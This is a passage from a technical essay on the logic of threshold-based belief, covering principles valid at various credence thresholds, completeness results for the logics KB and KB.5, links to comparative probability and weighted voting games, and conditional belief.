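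The principle that Van Eijck and Renne call strong commitment also separates c = 1/2 from higher thresholds. Under this principle, if an agent does not believe ¬φ and gives ¬φ∧ψ positive credence, then the agent believes φ∨ψ. At c = 1/2, not believing ¬φ means that φ has credence at least 1/2, and adding the credence of ¬φ∧ψ raises φ∨ψ above 1/2. Van Eijck's *Varieties of Belief and Probability* gives a countermodel for every higher threshold. The one for c = 0.9 has three worlds, with credences 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose φ is true only at the first world and ψ only at the second. Then ¬φ has credence 0.9, which is not above the threshold, so the agent does not believe it, but φ∨ψ has credence only 0.5.

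The table collects these results. In the last column, B stands for certainty.

| Principle | 0 < c < 1/2 | 1/2 ≤ c < 1 | Certainty (credence 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, M and N | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| ¬B⊥ | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Kφ∧Bψ→B(φ∧ψ) | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| D, Bφ→¬B¬φ | Fails | Valid | Valid |
| Bφ∨B¬φ | Valid | Fails | Fails |
| Strong commitment | Valid | Valid only at c = 1/2 | Fails |
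| C, Bφ∧Bψ→B(φ∧ψ) | Fails | Fails | Valid |
| Distribution axiom | Fails | Fails | Valid |
| T, Bφ→φ | Fails | Fails | Valid if the actual world always has positive credence |
| 4 and 5 (introspection) | Valid if the agent is certain of its own credences | Same condition | Same condition |

The entry for T under certainty assumes, as van Eijck and Renne do, that every world has positive probability and that the agent rules out only worlds that are not actual. Whatever has credence 1 is then true. T fails in the unit-interval example because, for each point, the agent is certain that the process will not pick it, and is wrong about the point it does pick. *A Vector Logic for Intensional Formal Semantics* (Quigley 2026) defines necessity more generally, as truth everywhere except on a set of measure zero, and gives the conditions the measures must meet for T, D, 4 and 5 to hold.

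### How much credence an inference can lose

C and the distribution axiom fail, but the premises' probabilities still limit how improbable the conclusion can be. The uncertainty of φ is defined as 1 − P(φ). Suppes proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, and Ernest Adams later made this result central to a logic of probability. Wherever the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the probability that some premise is false. That probability is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

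For a threshold believer, each premise has uncertainty below 1 − c. With two premises, the conclusion has uncertainty below 2(1−c), so its credence is above

1 − 2(1−c) = 2c − 1.

This is what remains of the distribution axiom. An agent with c = 0.9 who believes φ→ψ and φ has a credence above 0.8 in ψ. At c = 1/2 the bound is 0, so all that follows is that ψ has some credence. For n beliefs, the same reasoning gives their conjunction a credence above

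1 − n(1−c).

When 1 − n(1−c) is 0 or more, it is the highest possible lower bound on the credence of a conjunction of n beliefs. Suppose that each belief is false at just one world, a different world for each, and that each of these worlds has credence slightly below 1 − c. The conjunction is false at exactly these n worlds, so its credence is only slightly above 1 − n(1−c).

The bound also gives the largest number of beliefs that are always jointly consistent. If n(1−c) is at most 1, the conjunction of any n beliefs has positive credence, so all n are true in some world. If n(1−c) is above 1, a fair lottery with n tickets and exactly one winner is a counterexample. The credence that any given ticket loses is 1 − 1/n, which is above c, but there is no world where all n lose.

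At c = 0.9, any ten beliefs are jointly consistent, because each is false with credence below 0.1, so the credence that at least one is false is below 1. Eleven beliefs can be inconsistent. In an eleven-ticket lottery, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, with credence 10/11 (about 0.909), although one must win.

| Threshold c | Two beliefs: credence of the conjunction | Five beliefs: credence of the conjunction | Largest number of beliefs that are always consistent |
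|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Above 0 | No guarantee | 2 |
| 2/3 | Above 1/3 | No guarantee | 3 |
| 0.9 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | Above 0.98 | Above 0.95 | 100 |

In the race with equal chances, the agent believed that horse 1 would lose, that horse 2 would lose, and that they would not both lose. These three beliefs are inconsistent, so the row for 2/3 shows that no agent with a threshold of 2/3 or more can hold three beliefs of this form. Such an agent may believe two things without believing their conjunction, but it never believes that the conjunction is false.

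The last column also implies that different thresholds have different logics. For example, the principle that the conjunction of any ten beliefs has positive credence can be written with B and K. It is valid at c = 0.9, but a ten-ticket lottery refutes it at c = 0.89.

If two premises each have credence above (1+c)/2, their conclusion is guaranteed to have credence above the threshold c, because the premises' uncertainties add up to less than 1 − c. At c = 0.9, each premise must therefore have credence above 0.95. The horse race with chances 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 shows that this requirement can't be weakened, since the premises have credence exactly 0.95 and the conclusion has credence exactly 0.9, which is not above the threshold. Longer arguments require higher credences. With twenty premises, each would need a credence above 0.995.

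Adding up the premises' uncertainties can overstate the uncertainty of the conclusion when some premises are irrelevant or redundant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the premises p, q, r and s, which have uncertainties 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, and the conclusion p∧(q∨r). The uncertainties sum to 9/11, which guarantees the conclusion a probability of only 2/11. But s is irrelevant to the conclusion, and leaving it out lowers the bound to 5/11. The bound can be lowered further because the conclusion is false only if p is false or both q and r are false. The probability that q and r are both false is at most 2/11, so the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most 1/11 + 2/11 = 3/11. Adams and Levine proved a general version in 1975, in which each premise's uncertainty is multiplied by a weight for how essential the premise is. Here the weights are 1 for p, 1/2 each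 for q and r, and 0 for s.

Someone who relies on a long chain of probable steps therefore faces the full sum of the steps' uncertainties, since the chain fails if any step does. Several independent lines of evidence for one step reduce its contribution to that sum.

### Where introspection comes from

The introspection principles concern an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. BBφ is true if the agent has a credence above c that its credence in φ is above c. We can evaluate this in a model only if the model specifies the agent's credences at every world, because they may differ from world to world.

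Let P_w be the agent's credences at world w. Without a further assumption, nothing connects P_w to P_v, and introspection can fail. Take three worlds, u, v and w, with c = 1/2:

| World | Is p true? | Credence in u | Credence in v | Credence in w | Credence in p | Is Bp true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| v | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| w | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

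At u, the agent has credence 0.6 in p, so Bp is true there. But u is the only world where Bp is true, and the agent at u has credence only 0.3 in u. BBp is therefore false at u, so principle 4 (Bp → BBp) fails.

Axiom 5 also fails at u. The agent does not believe ¬p at u, where ¬p has credence 0.4. But it does believe ¬p at v and w, which have a combined credence of 0.7 at u. So at u the agent believes p and also believes that it believes ¬p.

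The failure of 4 looks bizarre for a person's beliefs, but it is unremarkable if P_w describes a machine, giving the probabilities of the state that follows w. Bp then means that the next state will probably be a p-state, and BBp that the machine will probably reach a state from which the next one will probably be a p-state. A machine with the numbers in the table starts at u and has a 0.6 chance of being in a p-state after one step. Once it has left u, it is in w from the next step on. It can therefore be in a p-state after two steps only if it stays at u on the first, so its chance of being in one then is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

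To obtain introspection, van Eijck and Renne divide the worlds into cells. The agent cannot distinguish worlds in the same cell, and its credences at w come from conditioning a single probability measure on the cell that contains w. The agent therefore has the same credences at every world in a cell, and gives the cell credence 1. If Bφ is true at w, it is true throughout the cell, so the agent is certain of it. This proves Bφ→KBφ and, since certainty implies belief, Bφ→BBφ. The same argument applied to ¬Bφ proves ¬Bφ→B¬Bφ.

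The argument depends on the assumption that the agent is certain of its own credences, not on the value of c. Van Eijck builds the same assumption into neighbourhood models by giving all the worlds in a cell the same neighbourhoods. Fagin and Halpern (1994) proposed a similar constraint, called uniformity, which requires the agent's probabilities at w to be the same at every world they apply to.

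Principles 4 and 5 hold at a world w if the agent there has a credence above c that its credences are exactly what they are, so full certainty is not required. If such an agent believes φ at w, it also believes φ at every world where it has the same credences, so its credence in Bφ is above c. The agent at u does not meet this condition, because its credence that it has the credences it does is 0.3. M, N, D and the bounds on lost credence hold whether or not the condition is met, because their proofs involve the credences at only one world.

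Introspection also becomes doubtful if the inner "probably" refers to a chance the agent does not know. *Logical (Conditional) Probability* considers a family of probability measures, one of which is correct, and a prior distribution over them. "Probably φ" means φ is probable when the measures are averaged using the prior. "Probably probably φ" means the correct measure is probably one on which φ is probable.

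Suppose the threshold is 1/2 and that a coin has two heads with probability 0.4, and otherwise has a 0.4 chance of landing heads. The average chance of heads is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the coin will probably land heads. But the probability that the chance of heads is above 1/2 is only 0.4, so it is not probable that the coin will probably land heads.

The converse can fail too. If there is a 0.6 probability that the coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, and otherwise it has two tails, then heads is probably probable, but it is not probable, because its average chance is only 0.36. The chapter concludes that no axiom can reduce "probably probably" to "probably" on this interpretation, because how the two are related depends on the particular measures and the prior.

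## What is the exact logic of threshold belief?

Threshold belief might obey further principles that M, N, D and the others do not imply. An exact logic for a threshold c is a set of axioms that proves exactly the sentences about B and K that hold for all credences. Finding one reduces to determining which neighbourhood models a probability measure could have produced.

### Agreeing measures

Probabilities determine neighbourhoods directly, since the neighbourhoods of w are the sets with credence above c at w. Van Eijck and Renne also study how to go from neighbourhoods to probabilities. A measure agrees with a neighbourhood model for threshold c if it gives every world positive probability and the neighbourhoods are exactly the sets of worlds with probability above c. Van Eijck and Renne's models are finite, and all worlds in a cell have the same neighbourhoods, so we can treat each cell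 separately. Here W is a single finite cell.

Whether an agreeing measure exists can depend on the threshold. In the earlier model with three worlds, the neighbourhoods are the sets with at least two members. Each world belongs to two of the three pairs, so the probabilities of the pairs add up to 2. An agreeing measure must give each pair a probability above c, because each pair is a neighbourhood, so 2 > 3c. The single worlds are not neighbourhoods, so each must have probability at most c. Their probabilities add up to 1, so 1 ≤ 3c. An agreeing measure can therefore exist only if c is at least 1/3 and below 2/3, so an agent with a threshold of 0.9 could not have these beliefs. For every c in that range, equal credences agree with the model.

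Other models have no agreeing measure for any threshold. Suppose there are four worlds, and the neighbourhoods are all the sets that include {1,2} or {3,4}. M and N hold, and the agent does not believe a contradiction. But {1,2} and {3,4} together contain the same worlds as {1,3} and {2,4}, so

P({1,2}) + P({3,4}) = P({1,3}) + P({2,4}).

The left side is above 2c because both sets are neighbourhoods. The right side is at most 2c because neither set is.

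This agent violates D, since it believes {1,2} and also believes its complement. Van Eijck and Renne adapt a subtler model from a 1979 paper by Walley and Fine. It has seven worlds, and its neighbourhoods are all the sets that include at least one of these triples:

{5,6,7}, {1,2,7}, {1,4,6}, {2,4,5}, {1,3,5}, {3,4,7}, {2,3,6}.

Any two of the triples have exactly one world in common, so the complement of a triple includes no triple and is not a neighbourhood. D holds because a set and its complement could both be neighbourhoods only if two triples were disjoint. Less obviously, for every set of worlds, either the set or its complement includes a triple. So whenever the agent does not believe ¬φ, it believes φ, which is more than strong commitment requires.

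Suppose a measure agreed with this model. Each world lies in exactly three triples, so the probabilities of the seven triples add up to 3. Each triple has probability above c, so 3 > 7c. Each world also lies in the complements of the other four triples, so the probabilities of the seven complements add up to 4. No complement has probability above c, so 4 ≤ 7c. No c satisfies both inequalities, so no measure agrees with this model.

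### KB, a logic that is sound but incomplete

Van Eijck and Renne's basic logic, KB, adds the following principles to propositional logic.

| Principle of KB | What it means |
|---|---|
| The S5 principles for K | K is normal and satisfies T, 4 and 5 |
| B⊤ | The agent believes the tautology |
| ¬B⊥ | The agent does not believe a contradiction |
| K(φ→ψ)→(Bφ→Bψ) | The agent believes whatever it is certain follows from a single belief |
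| Bφ→KBφ | The agent is certain of what it believes |
| ¬Bφ→K¬Bφ | The agent is certain of what it does not believe |

KB is sound for every threshold between 0 and 1. It is also sound and complete for the finite neighbourhood models that satisfy the matching conditions, but those models include the seven-world model, which no credences could produce.

To find a theorem that KB lacks, van Eijck and Renne describe this model in a single sentence. Let p₁ be true only at world 1, p₂ only at world 2, and so on. The sentence specifies that the agent is certain that exactly one of p₁, …, p₇ is true, and it specifies for each of the 128 sets of worlds whether the agent believes it. The agent believes 64 of them. No credences make this sentence true at any threshold, so its negation is valid for threshold belief. KB does not prove the negation, because the sentence is true in a neighbourhood model.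 KB is therefore incomplete for every threshold.

### The Scott scheme and KB.5

Van Eijck and Renne obtain a complete logic for c = 1/2, called KB.5, by adding D, strong commitment and a third principle, the Scott scheme. Its name comes from Dana Scott, who published the underlying theorem in 1964. The scheme has an instance for every number m and every choice of sentences φ₁, …, φₘ and ψ₁, …, ψₘ:

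If the agent is certain that at least as many ψs as φs are true, believes φ₁, and does not believe the negation of any of φ₂, …, φₘ, then it believes at least one of the ψs.

The scheme holds at c = 1/2 because the credences of several sentences add up to the expected number of true sentences among them. Since φ₁ has credence above 1/2 and every other φ has credence at least 1/2, the expected number of true φs is above m/2. The agent is certain that at least as many ψs are true, so the expected number of true ψs is also above m/2. There are m ψs, so at least one has credence above 1/2.

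The scheme mentions numbers of sentences, but each instance is an ordinary sentence about B and K. For m = 2, the agent is certain that at least as many ψs as φs are true exactly when it is certain of

(¬φ₁∧¬φ₂) ∨ (ψ₁∧ψ₂) ∨ (¬(φ₁∧φ₂)∧(ψ₁∨ψ₂)).

For larger m, one can list the permitted combinations in the same way. For m = 1, the scheme is the KB principle that if an agent believes p and is certain that p implies q, then it believes q. That principle is therefore redundant in KB.5, and so is ¬B⊥, which follows from D and B⊤.

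The seven-world model violates the scheme. Let the φs be the seven triples and the ψs their complements. At every world three φs and four ψs are true, so the agent is certain that more ψs than φs are true. It believes all the φs, so by the scheme it should believe one of the ψs. But by D it believes none of them, since each is the negation of a φ.

A shorter instance with m = 2 also works. The triples {5,6,7} and {1,4,6} share world 6. Swapping worlds 5 and 4 between them gives {4,6,7} and {1,5,6}, and each world appears as often in the new pair as in the original pair. The agent believes both original triples but neither new set, because neither is one of the seven triples.

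The scheme fails for thresholds above 1/2. In the race between three equally likely horses, suppose belief requires a credence above 2/3. Let φ₁ be "some horse wins" and φ₂ "horse 3 wins". Let ψ₁ be "horse 1 or horse 3 wins" and ψ₂ "horse 2 or horse 3 wins". If horse 3 wins, all four sentences are true. Otherwise one φ and one ψ are true, so there are always as many true ψs as true φs. The agent is certain of φ₁ and does not believe ¬φ₂, whose credence is exactly 2/3. But it believes neither ψ₁ nor ψ₂, because each also has a credence of exactly 2/3.

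Below 1/2 the scheme remains valid, like strong commitment, but D does not. KB.5 is therefore sound only at c = 1/2.

Van Eijck and Renne credit the completeness of this logic to Wolfgang Lenzen, who proved it in 1980. Lenzen's version differs slightly because it allows worlds with probability 0, so an agent can be certain of something false. Van Eijck and Renne describe converting either version into the other as trivial.

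### How counting yields a measure

The hard part of proving Lenzen's theorem is constructing a probability measure for any neighbourhood model that satisfies the conditions of KB.5. The proof represents each set of worlds X as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each world in X. Adding these lists position by position counts how many of the sets contain each world. A linear function on the lists assigns a number to each world, and its value for X is the sum of the numbers for the worlds in X. This function is a probability measure if no set has a negative value and the function is scaled so that the numbers for all the worlds add up to 1.

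Scott's theorem gives the conditions under which a suitable linear function exists. It concerns a finite collection of lists of rational numbers that contains the negative of each of its members. Suppose that some of the lists are marked. Then there is a linear function that is non-negative on exactly the marked lists if and only if:

- for every list x in the collection, x or −x is marked;
- whenever some marked lists add up to zero, the negative of each of them is marked too.

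The second condition is necessary because non-negative values that add up to zero must each be zero, so the function is also non-negative on the negatives. Scott proved that the two conditions are also sufficient.

To apply the theorem, we mark the list for every set, because probabilities are not negative. We also mark the list for X minus the list for its complement whenever the complement is not a neighbourhood, because X must then be at least as probable as its complement. The collection consists of the marked lists and their negatives, so it satisfies the first condition.

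For the second condition, suppose that marked differences for the sets X₁, …, Xₘ add up to zero. Then every world occurs in these sets exactly as often as in their complements. None of the complements is a neighbourhood, because the differences are marked. If X₁ were a neighbourhood, the Scott scheme would make one of the complements a neighbourhood. So X₁ is not a neighbourhood, and the reverse difference, the complement's list minus that of X₁, is marked. The same argument applies to the other sets.

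If the sum also contains the lists of some non-empty sets, then some world occurs more often in the complements than in X₁, …, Xₘ. We can add this world to one of the Xs that lacks it. The enlarged set is a neighbourhood by strong commitment, and every world still occurs at least as often in the complements as in the Xs. The Scott scheme again implies that one of the complements is a neighbourhood, which is a contradiction. So no such sum exists.

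Scott's theorem now provides the linear function. A set is a neighbourhood exactly when its value is greater than that of its complement. After dividing by the value of W, this means that its probability is above 1/2. If the model has several cells, one constructs a measure for each and averages them. (The published formula adds the measures without dividing by the number of cells, so the total probability comes out as the number of cells instead of 1.)

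The completeness proof covers only one agent. It requires every set of worlds in a cell to be definable by a sentence, which holds because the model is built so that worlds in the same cell differ only in non-modal facts. With two agents, worlds that the first cannot tell apart may differ in what the second believes. Van Eijck and Renne therefore left completeness for several agents to future work.

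### The parallel with comparative probability

A similar gap appeared earlier in the study of comparisons such as "X is no more probable than Y", written X ⪯ Y. Bruno de Finetti proposed five axioms for finite sets of worlds. The first two are that W ⪯ ∅ is false and ∅ ⪯ X is true for every X. Any two sets are comparable, and the relation is transitive. Finally, if Z is disjoint from X and Y, adding it to both makes no difference, so X ⪯ Y exactly when X∪Z ⪯ Y∪Z. De Finetti conjectured that every relation satisfying these axioms has a measure P such that X ⪯ Y exactly when P(X) ≤ P(Y).

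Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959 with a relation on five worlds. It satisfies all the axioms and includes four strict comparisons, where ≺ means "less probable than":

- {3} ≺ {1,2}
- {2,4} ≺ {1,3}
- {1,5} ≺ {2,3}
- {1,2,3} ≺ {4,5}

Across the four comparisons, worlds 1, 2 and 3 each occur twice on each side, and worlds 4 and 5 each occur once on each side. No probability measure can satisfy all four, because the total probabilities on the two sides would be equal, while each comparison requires the left to be smaller. De Finetti's last axiom cancels worlds that occur on both sides of a single comparison, but here the worlds cancel only when all four comparisons are taken together.

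*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) recounts that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg closed the gap with an infinite list of finite cancellation axioms. These exclude every set of comparisons, of any size, that cancels in this way. Scott restated their conditions in terms of linear algebra in 1964. Van Eijck and Renne say that KB corresponds to de Finetti's axioms and KB.5 to those of Kraft, Pratt, Seidenberg and Scott.

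Believing a proposition at threshold c = 1/2 means taking it to be more probable than its negation, so KB.5 is a theory of comparative probability that compares a proposition only with its negation.

### Thresholds other than 1/2

In 2014 van Eijck and Renne knew of no complete logic for any other threshold, and they named this as their main open question. They proposed some principles as a starting point, one of which generalises strong commitment. At c = 0.9, not believing ¬φ means giving φ a credence of at least 0.1. So if the agent does not believe the negation of any of nine mutually exclusive claims, their disjunction has credence at least 0.9. Adding any further possibility with positive credence raises that credence above the threshold.

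A second proposal weakens the Scott scheme so that it holds at every threshold:

If the agent believes all the φs and is certain that at least as many ψs as φs are true, then it believes at least one of the ψs.

Van Eijck and Renne called this scheme WS and suspected that a version specific to each threshold might be needed.

*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) developed a method that provides such versions. The paper mainly studies a stricter account of belief, on which an agent's strongest belief must be stable, meaning that its credence stays above a threshold t after the agent learns anything compatible with it. For every rational t in [1/2, 1), Mierzewski characterises the ways of revising beliefs that this account allows. The key axiom modifies Scott's condition by weighting the occurrences of a world, so that if t = p/(p+q), a world counts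 p times in some positions and q times in others.

The weights express the threshold t as a ratio of the likelihoods of φ and ¬φ. For t = 0.9, p is 9 and q is 1, because φ has credence above 0.9 exactly when it is more than nine times as likely as ¬φ. Mierzewski points out that the method therefore also straightforwardly answers van Eijck and Renne's question, but leaves the details for another occasion.

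For threshold belief the details are short, and the betting interpretation makes them easy to follow. If a ticket costs c dollars and pays one dollar, the agent expects a profit from buying one on each φ it believes. If it does not believe ψ, then P(ψ) is at most c, so it expects no loss from selling someone else a ticket on ψ at the same price. Let the agent buy tickets on m sentences φ₁, …, φₘ that it believes and sell tickets on n sentences ψ₁, …, ψₙ that it does not. Its profit is then

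(number of true φs − number of true ψs) − c(m − n).

If the agent buys at least one ticket, its expected profit is positive, so there must be some world it leaves open where it makes a profit. This gives a valid principle for threshold c:

- If the agent believes φ₁, …, φₘ, where m is at least 1, and is certain that the number of true φs minus the number of true ψs is at most c(m − n), then it believes at least one of the ψs.

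When there are no ψs, the conclusion is a contradiction, so the agent cannot believe all of the φs. An agent that only sells tickets has an expected profit of at least 0. It cannot face a possible loss without also having a possible gain, which gives a further principle:

- If the agent is certain that at least cn of the n sentences ψ₁, …, ψₙ are true, and not certain that exactly cn are true, then it believes at least one of them.

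D, strong commitment and the Scott scheme are all special cases when c = 1/2. To obtain D, for example, suppose the agent buys tickets on φ and ¬φ. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent at best breaks even and therefore cannot believe both φ and ¬φ.

Adding the two betting principles to KB gives a complete logic for any rational threshold. If a finite model has no agreeing measure, there is no solution to the inequalities that require probability above c for each neighbourhood, at most c for every other set, and above 0 for each world. By a theorem of Motzkin's, which Mierzewski also uses, whole-number multiples of these inequalities then add up to a contradiction. Each neighbourhood in the sum corresponds to buying a ticket, and each of the other sets to selling one, so the sum describes a collection of bets that violates one of the two principles. The rest of van Eijck and Renne's completeness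 proof works at any threshold, because it needs only that every set of worlds in a cell is definable by a sentence.

The ten-ticket lottery showed that 0.89 and 0.9 have different logics, and the same is true of any two thresholds. For any two, some fraction *a*/*b* is greater than the lower threshold and no greater than the higher one. The logic of the higher threshold includes the principle that an agent who is certain that at most *a* of *b* sentences are true does not believe all *b* of them. This is because the credences of the *b* sentences add up to at most *a*, so they cannot all be above *a*/*b*. The principle fails at the lower threshold. In one counterexample, *b* equally likely worlds are arranged in a circle, and each sentence is true at *a* neighbouring worlds, starting from a different world each time. Exactly *a* of the sentences are true at every world, and each has credence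 *a*/*b*, so the agent believes them all.

### An unspecified threshold and weighted voting

If we know what an agent believes but not its threshold, we can ask whether its beliefs agree with some probability measure at some threshold. Game theorists have studied the same question about voting since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games.

A simple game consists of a finite set of players and a set of winning coalitions, such that adding players to a winning coalition never makes it lose. The game is weighted if each player can be given a non-negative weight so that a coalition wins exactly when its total weight reaches a fixed quota. If we treat players as worlds and winning coalitions as believed propositions, the weights are credences and the quota is the threshold. Belief requires exceeding the threshold rather than just reaching it, but this makes no difference with finitely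 many coalitions, because there is always a gap between the heaviest losing coalition and the lightest winning one, and the threshold can lie anywhere in it. The gap also lets us give a tiny positive weight to any player whose weight is zero.

*Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games* (Gvozdeva and Slinko 2009) gives the United Nations Security Council as an example. A resolution needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent ones. Weights of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each of the others, with a quota of 39, produce this rule. The weights total 45, so the corresponding agent gives five worlds a credence of 7/45 each and ten worlds 1/45 each. With a threshold of 0.85, it believes exactly the propositions that include all five of the more likely worlds and at least four of the other ten.

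A game is trade robust if no exchange of players turns a list of winning coalitions into a list of losing ones. A list may repeat a coalition, and the exchange must keep each player's total number of appearances the same. Alan Taylor and William Zwicker proved in 1992 that a game is weighted exactly when it is trade robust. According to Gvozdeva and Slinko, Elgot had already proved an equivalent result. In the four-world model, exchanging world 2 for world 3 turns {1,2} and {3,4} into {1,3} and {2,4}, so the model is not trade robust.

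Van Eijck and Renne's scheme WS imposes this condition on neighbourhoods. WS allows the ψs to be true more often than the φs, whereas a trade keeps the numbers equal. The two conditions are still equivalent because, by M, removing worlds from a set that is not a neighbourhood cannot make it one. A finite model of KB therefore satisfies WS exactly when each of its cells has an agreeing measure for some threshold.

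KB with WS therefore proves exactly the principles that hold at every threshold. Van Eijck and Renne were right to suspect that WS would not be enough for a particular threshold. The three-world model satisfies WS but has no agreeing measure at c = 0.9.

Adding D as well gives the logic of a threshold that is at least 1/2 but otherwise unspecified. To see this, suppose a model satisfies D and has an agreeing measure for some threshold c < 1/2. If X is a neighbourhood, its complement is not, so the complement has probability at most c and X has probability at least 1 − c > 1/2. Sets that are not neighbourhoods have probability at most c < 1/2. The same measure therefore agrees with the model at a threshold of 1/2.

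The results on voting also show how many instances of WS one needs. Taylor and Zwicker proved that for a game with n players, it is enough to check lists of up to 2^(2ⁿ) coalitions. Gvozdeva and Slinko reduced this to (n+1)·n^(n/2). For seven players, the bound falls from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ to about 7,260. Most non-weighted games fail for a list of two coalitions, but for every m, some non-weighted game passes the test for all lists of up to m coalitions. No fixed length is therefore enough for the logic of belief either, and WS has to remain an infinite scheme.

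The triples in the seven-world model are the lines of the Fano plane, the smallest projective plane, and von Neumann and Morgenstern used them to define a seven-player game. Gvozdeva and Slinko show that this game is not even roughly weighted, meaning that no weights work even if coalitions whose weight exactly equals the quota may either win or lose. An agent with the corresponding beliefs therefore could not explain them by saying that it decides borderline cases individually. Some six-player games in which exactly one of each coalition and its complement wins are also not weighted, but all of these are roughly weighted. In Gvozdeva and Slinko's six-player example, every player has the same weight, and only the choices between coalitions of three are arbitrary.

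When an agreeing measure exists, there are many others. In the three-world model with c = 1/2, any measure agrees if it gives each world a positive probability below 1/2. An agent with credences of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 therefore has the same beliefs as one that considers the three worlds equally likely. Looking for the simplest measure does not always identify a unique one. *Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games and Integer Weights of Weighted Simple Games* (2021) notes that every weighted game has whole-number weights, but that in 1956 Isbell found a twelve-player game in which more than one choice of such weights has the smallest possible sum.

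## What can a single threshold operator not express?

Eva and Tom each have a threshold of 1/2 and consider three worlds possible. Eva's credences in worlds 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and Tom's are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Neither gives any single world a credence above 1/2, and both give every pair of worlds a credence of at least 0.6. They therefore have the same beliefs, namely every set of at least two worlds.

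Now both learn that world 3 is not actual. Conditioning raises Eva's credence in world 1 to 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53, so she believes that world 1 is actual. It raises Tom's only to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and he believes instead that world 2 is actual.

Current threshold beliefs therefore do not determine future ones, and raising the threshold does not help. At c = 0.9, an agent with credences of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 in worlds 1, 2 and 3 believes only {1,2} and the set of all worlds, and so does an agent with credences of 0.5, 0.41 and 0.09. If both learn that world 2 is not actual, the credence in world 1 rises to about 0.98 for the first agent and about 0.85 for the second, so only the first comes to believe {1}.

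Every sentence built from B and K has the same truth value for Eva as for Tom, so no such sentence can express the difference between them, though several richer languages can.

### Conditional belief

A rule that computes new beliefs from only the old beliefs and the news must give Eva and Tom the same new beliefs, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The simplest such rule intersects each believed proposition with the set of worlds that the news leaves open. Van Eijck and Renne proposed it in 2016 as a "poor man's Bayesian update" and stated that it always produces another model of the same kind. Eva is a counterexample, because intersecting {1,3} and {2,3} with {1,2} gives {1} and {2}. She would then believe that world 1 is actual and also that world 2 is, which violates D.

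*Conditional Belief, Knowledge and Probability* (van Eijck and Li, 2017) describes a case where the rule produces a contradiction. Alice holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets and believes that it will win, so her neighbourhoods are all the sets that contain the world where it wins. She then learns that a different ticket has won. This eliminates the world where her ticket wins, so the rule turns her belief that it will win into the empty set.

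Van Eijck and Li's solution is to list in advance what the agent would believe under each supposition. A conditional neighbourhood function assigns to each world w and each set of worlds X the propositions that the agent at w believes supposing X. The matching operator B(ψ|φ) means that the agent believes ψ supposing φ, with a threshold of 1/2. The function must meet four conditions:

- Each proposition believed under X contains only worlds in X that the agent leaves open.
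- If the agent is certain that two suppositions are equivalent, it has the same beliefs under both.
- D holds under every supposition.
- Strong commitment holds under every supposition.

M follows from strong commitment and D. Suppose that under X the agent believes Y but not some set Z that strictly contains Y. Since it does not believe Z, strong commitment implies that it believes every set that strictly contains the part of X outside Z. The part of X outside Y is such a set, so the agent believes both Y and its complement in X, which contradicts D.

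Under a supposition that the agent has ruled out, it believes nothing, not even the tautology. Certainty is therefore definable, since Kφ holds exactly when the agent does not believe ⊤ supposing ¬φ. Van Eijck and Li prove that a calculus based on these conditions is sound and complete for conditional neighbourhood models. (The published axiom for strong commitment covers only beliefs without a supposition, but completeness requires it under every supposition.)

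Learning is now easy to describe. If [φ]χ means that χ is true after everyone learns φ, provided φ is true, then the central principle is

[φ]B(χ|ψ) ↔ (φ → B([φ]χ | φ∧[φ]ψ)).

When ψ and χ contain no modal operators, this means that after learning φ, the agent will believe supposing ψ what it now believes supposing φ∧ψ. The inner occurrences of [φ] matter for sentences such as "it is raining and Alice does not believe it", which can be true before Alice learns it and false afterwards.

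Repeatedly applying principles like this one eliminates the learning operator from any sentence, so adding the operator to the language of conditional belief does not let it express anything new. Adding the operator to the language of B and K does let it express more, because "after learning that world 3 is not actual, the agent believes that world 1 is actual" is true of Eva and false of Tom.

Of the four conditions, only the second connects beliefs under different suppositions, and it applies only if the agent is certain that the suppositions are equivalent. Probability also connects beliefs under suppositions that are not equivalent. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, transferred from action to belief, is an example:

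B(ψ|φ) ∧ B(ψ|¬φ) → B(ψ|⊤).

An agent who believes whatever has a credence above a threshold must believe ψ if she believes it both given φ and given ¬φ, because P(ψ) is a weighted average of P(ψ|φ) and P(ψ|¬φ). Van Eijck and Li show that this principle can fail in conditional neighbourhood models, using an example adapted from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls, 30 green balls, and 60 balls that are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. Alice distrusts unknown odds. If she supposes that the ball drawn is red or yellow, she bets on red, and if she supposes that it is green or blue, she bets on green. Under each supposition she believes that the ball is red or green. Without a supposition, she believes only propositions that cover at least three of the four colours, so she does not believe that the ball is red or green. The calculus is therefore incomplete for agents with credences,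 but it is general enough to cover people who, like Alice, avoid ambiguous bets.

How belief changes with learning also supports an argument for the Lockean thesis. The usual objection, that the thesis violates C, concerns one agent at one time. But the thesis extends easily to several agents, each with their own credences, and high conditional probability obeys the same law of learning as conditional belief in models that rank worlds by plausibility without numbers. If an attitude is defined by how it changes in response to information, then belief and high probability are plausibly the same attitude.

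The shared law seems too weak to establish this. In the plausibility models, an agent believes whatever is true at all the most plausible worlds that fit the supposition, so its beliefs satisfy C, while threshold beliefs do not. Two attitudes can therefore satisfy the same law of learning and still differ in what an agent should believe before it learns anything.

### Comparing two claims

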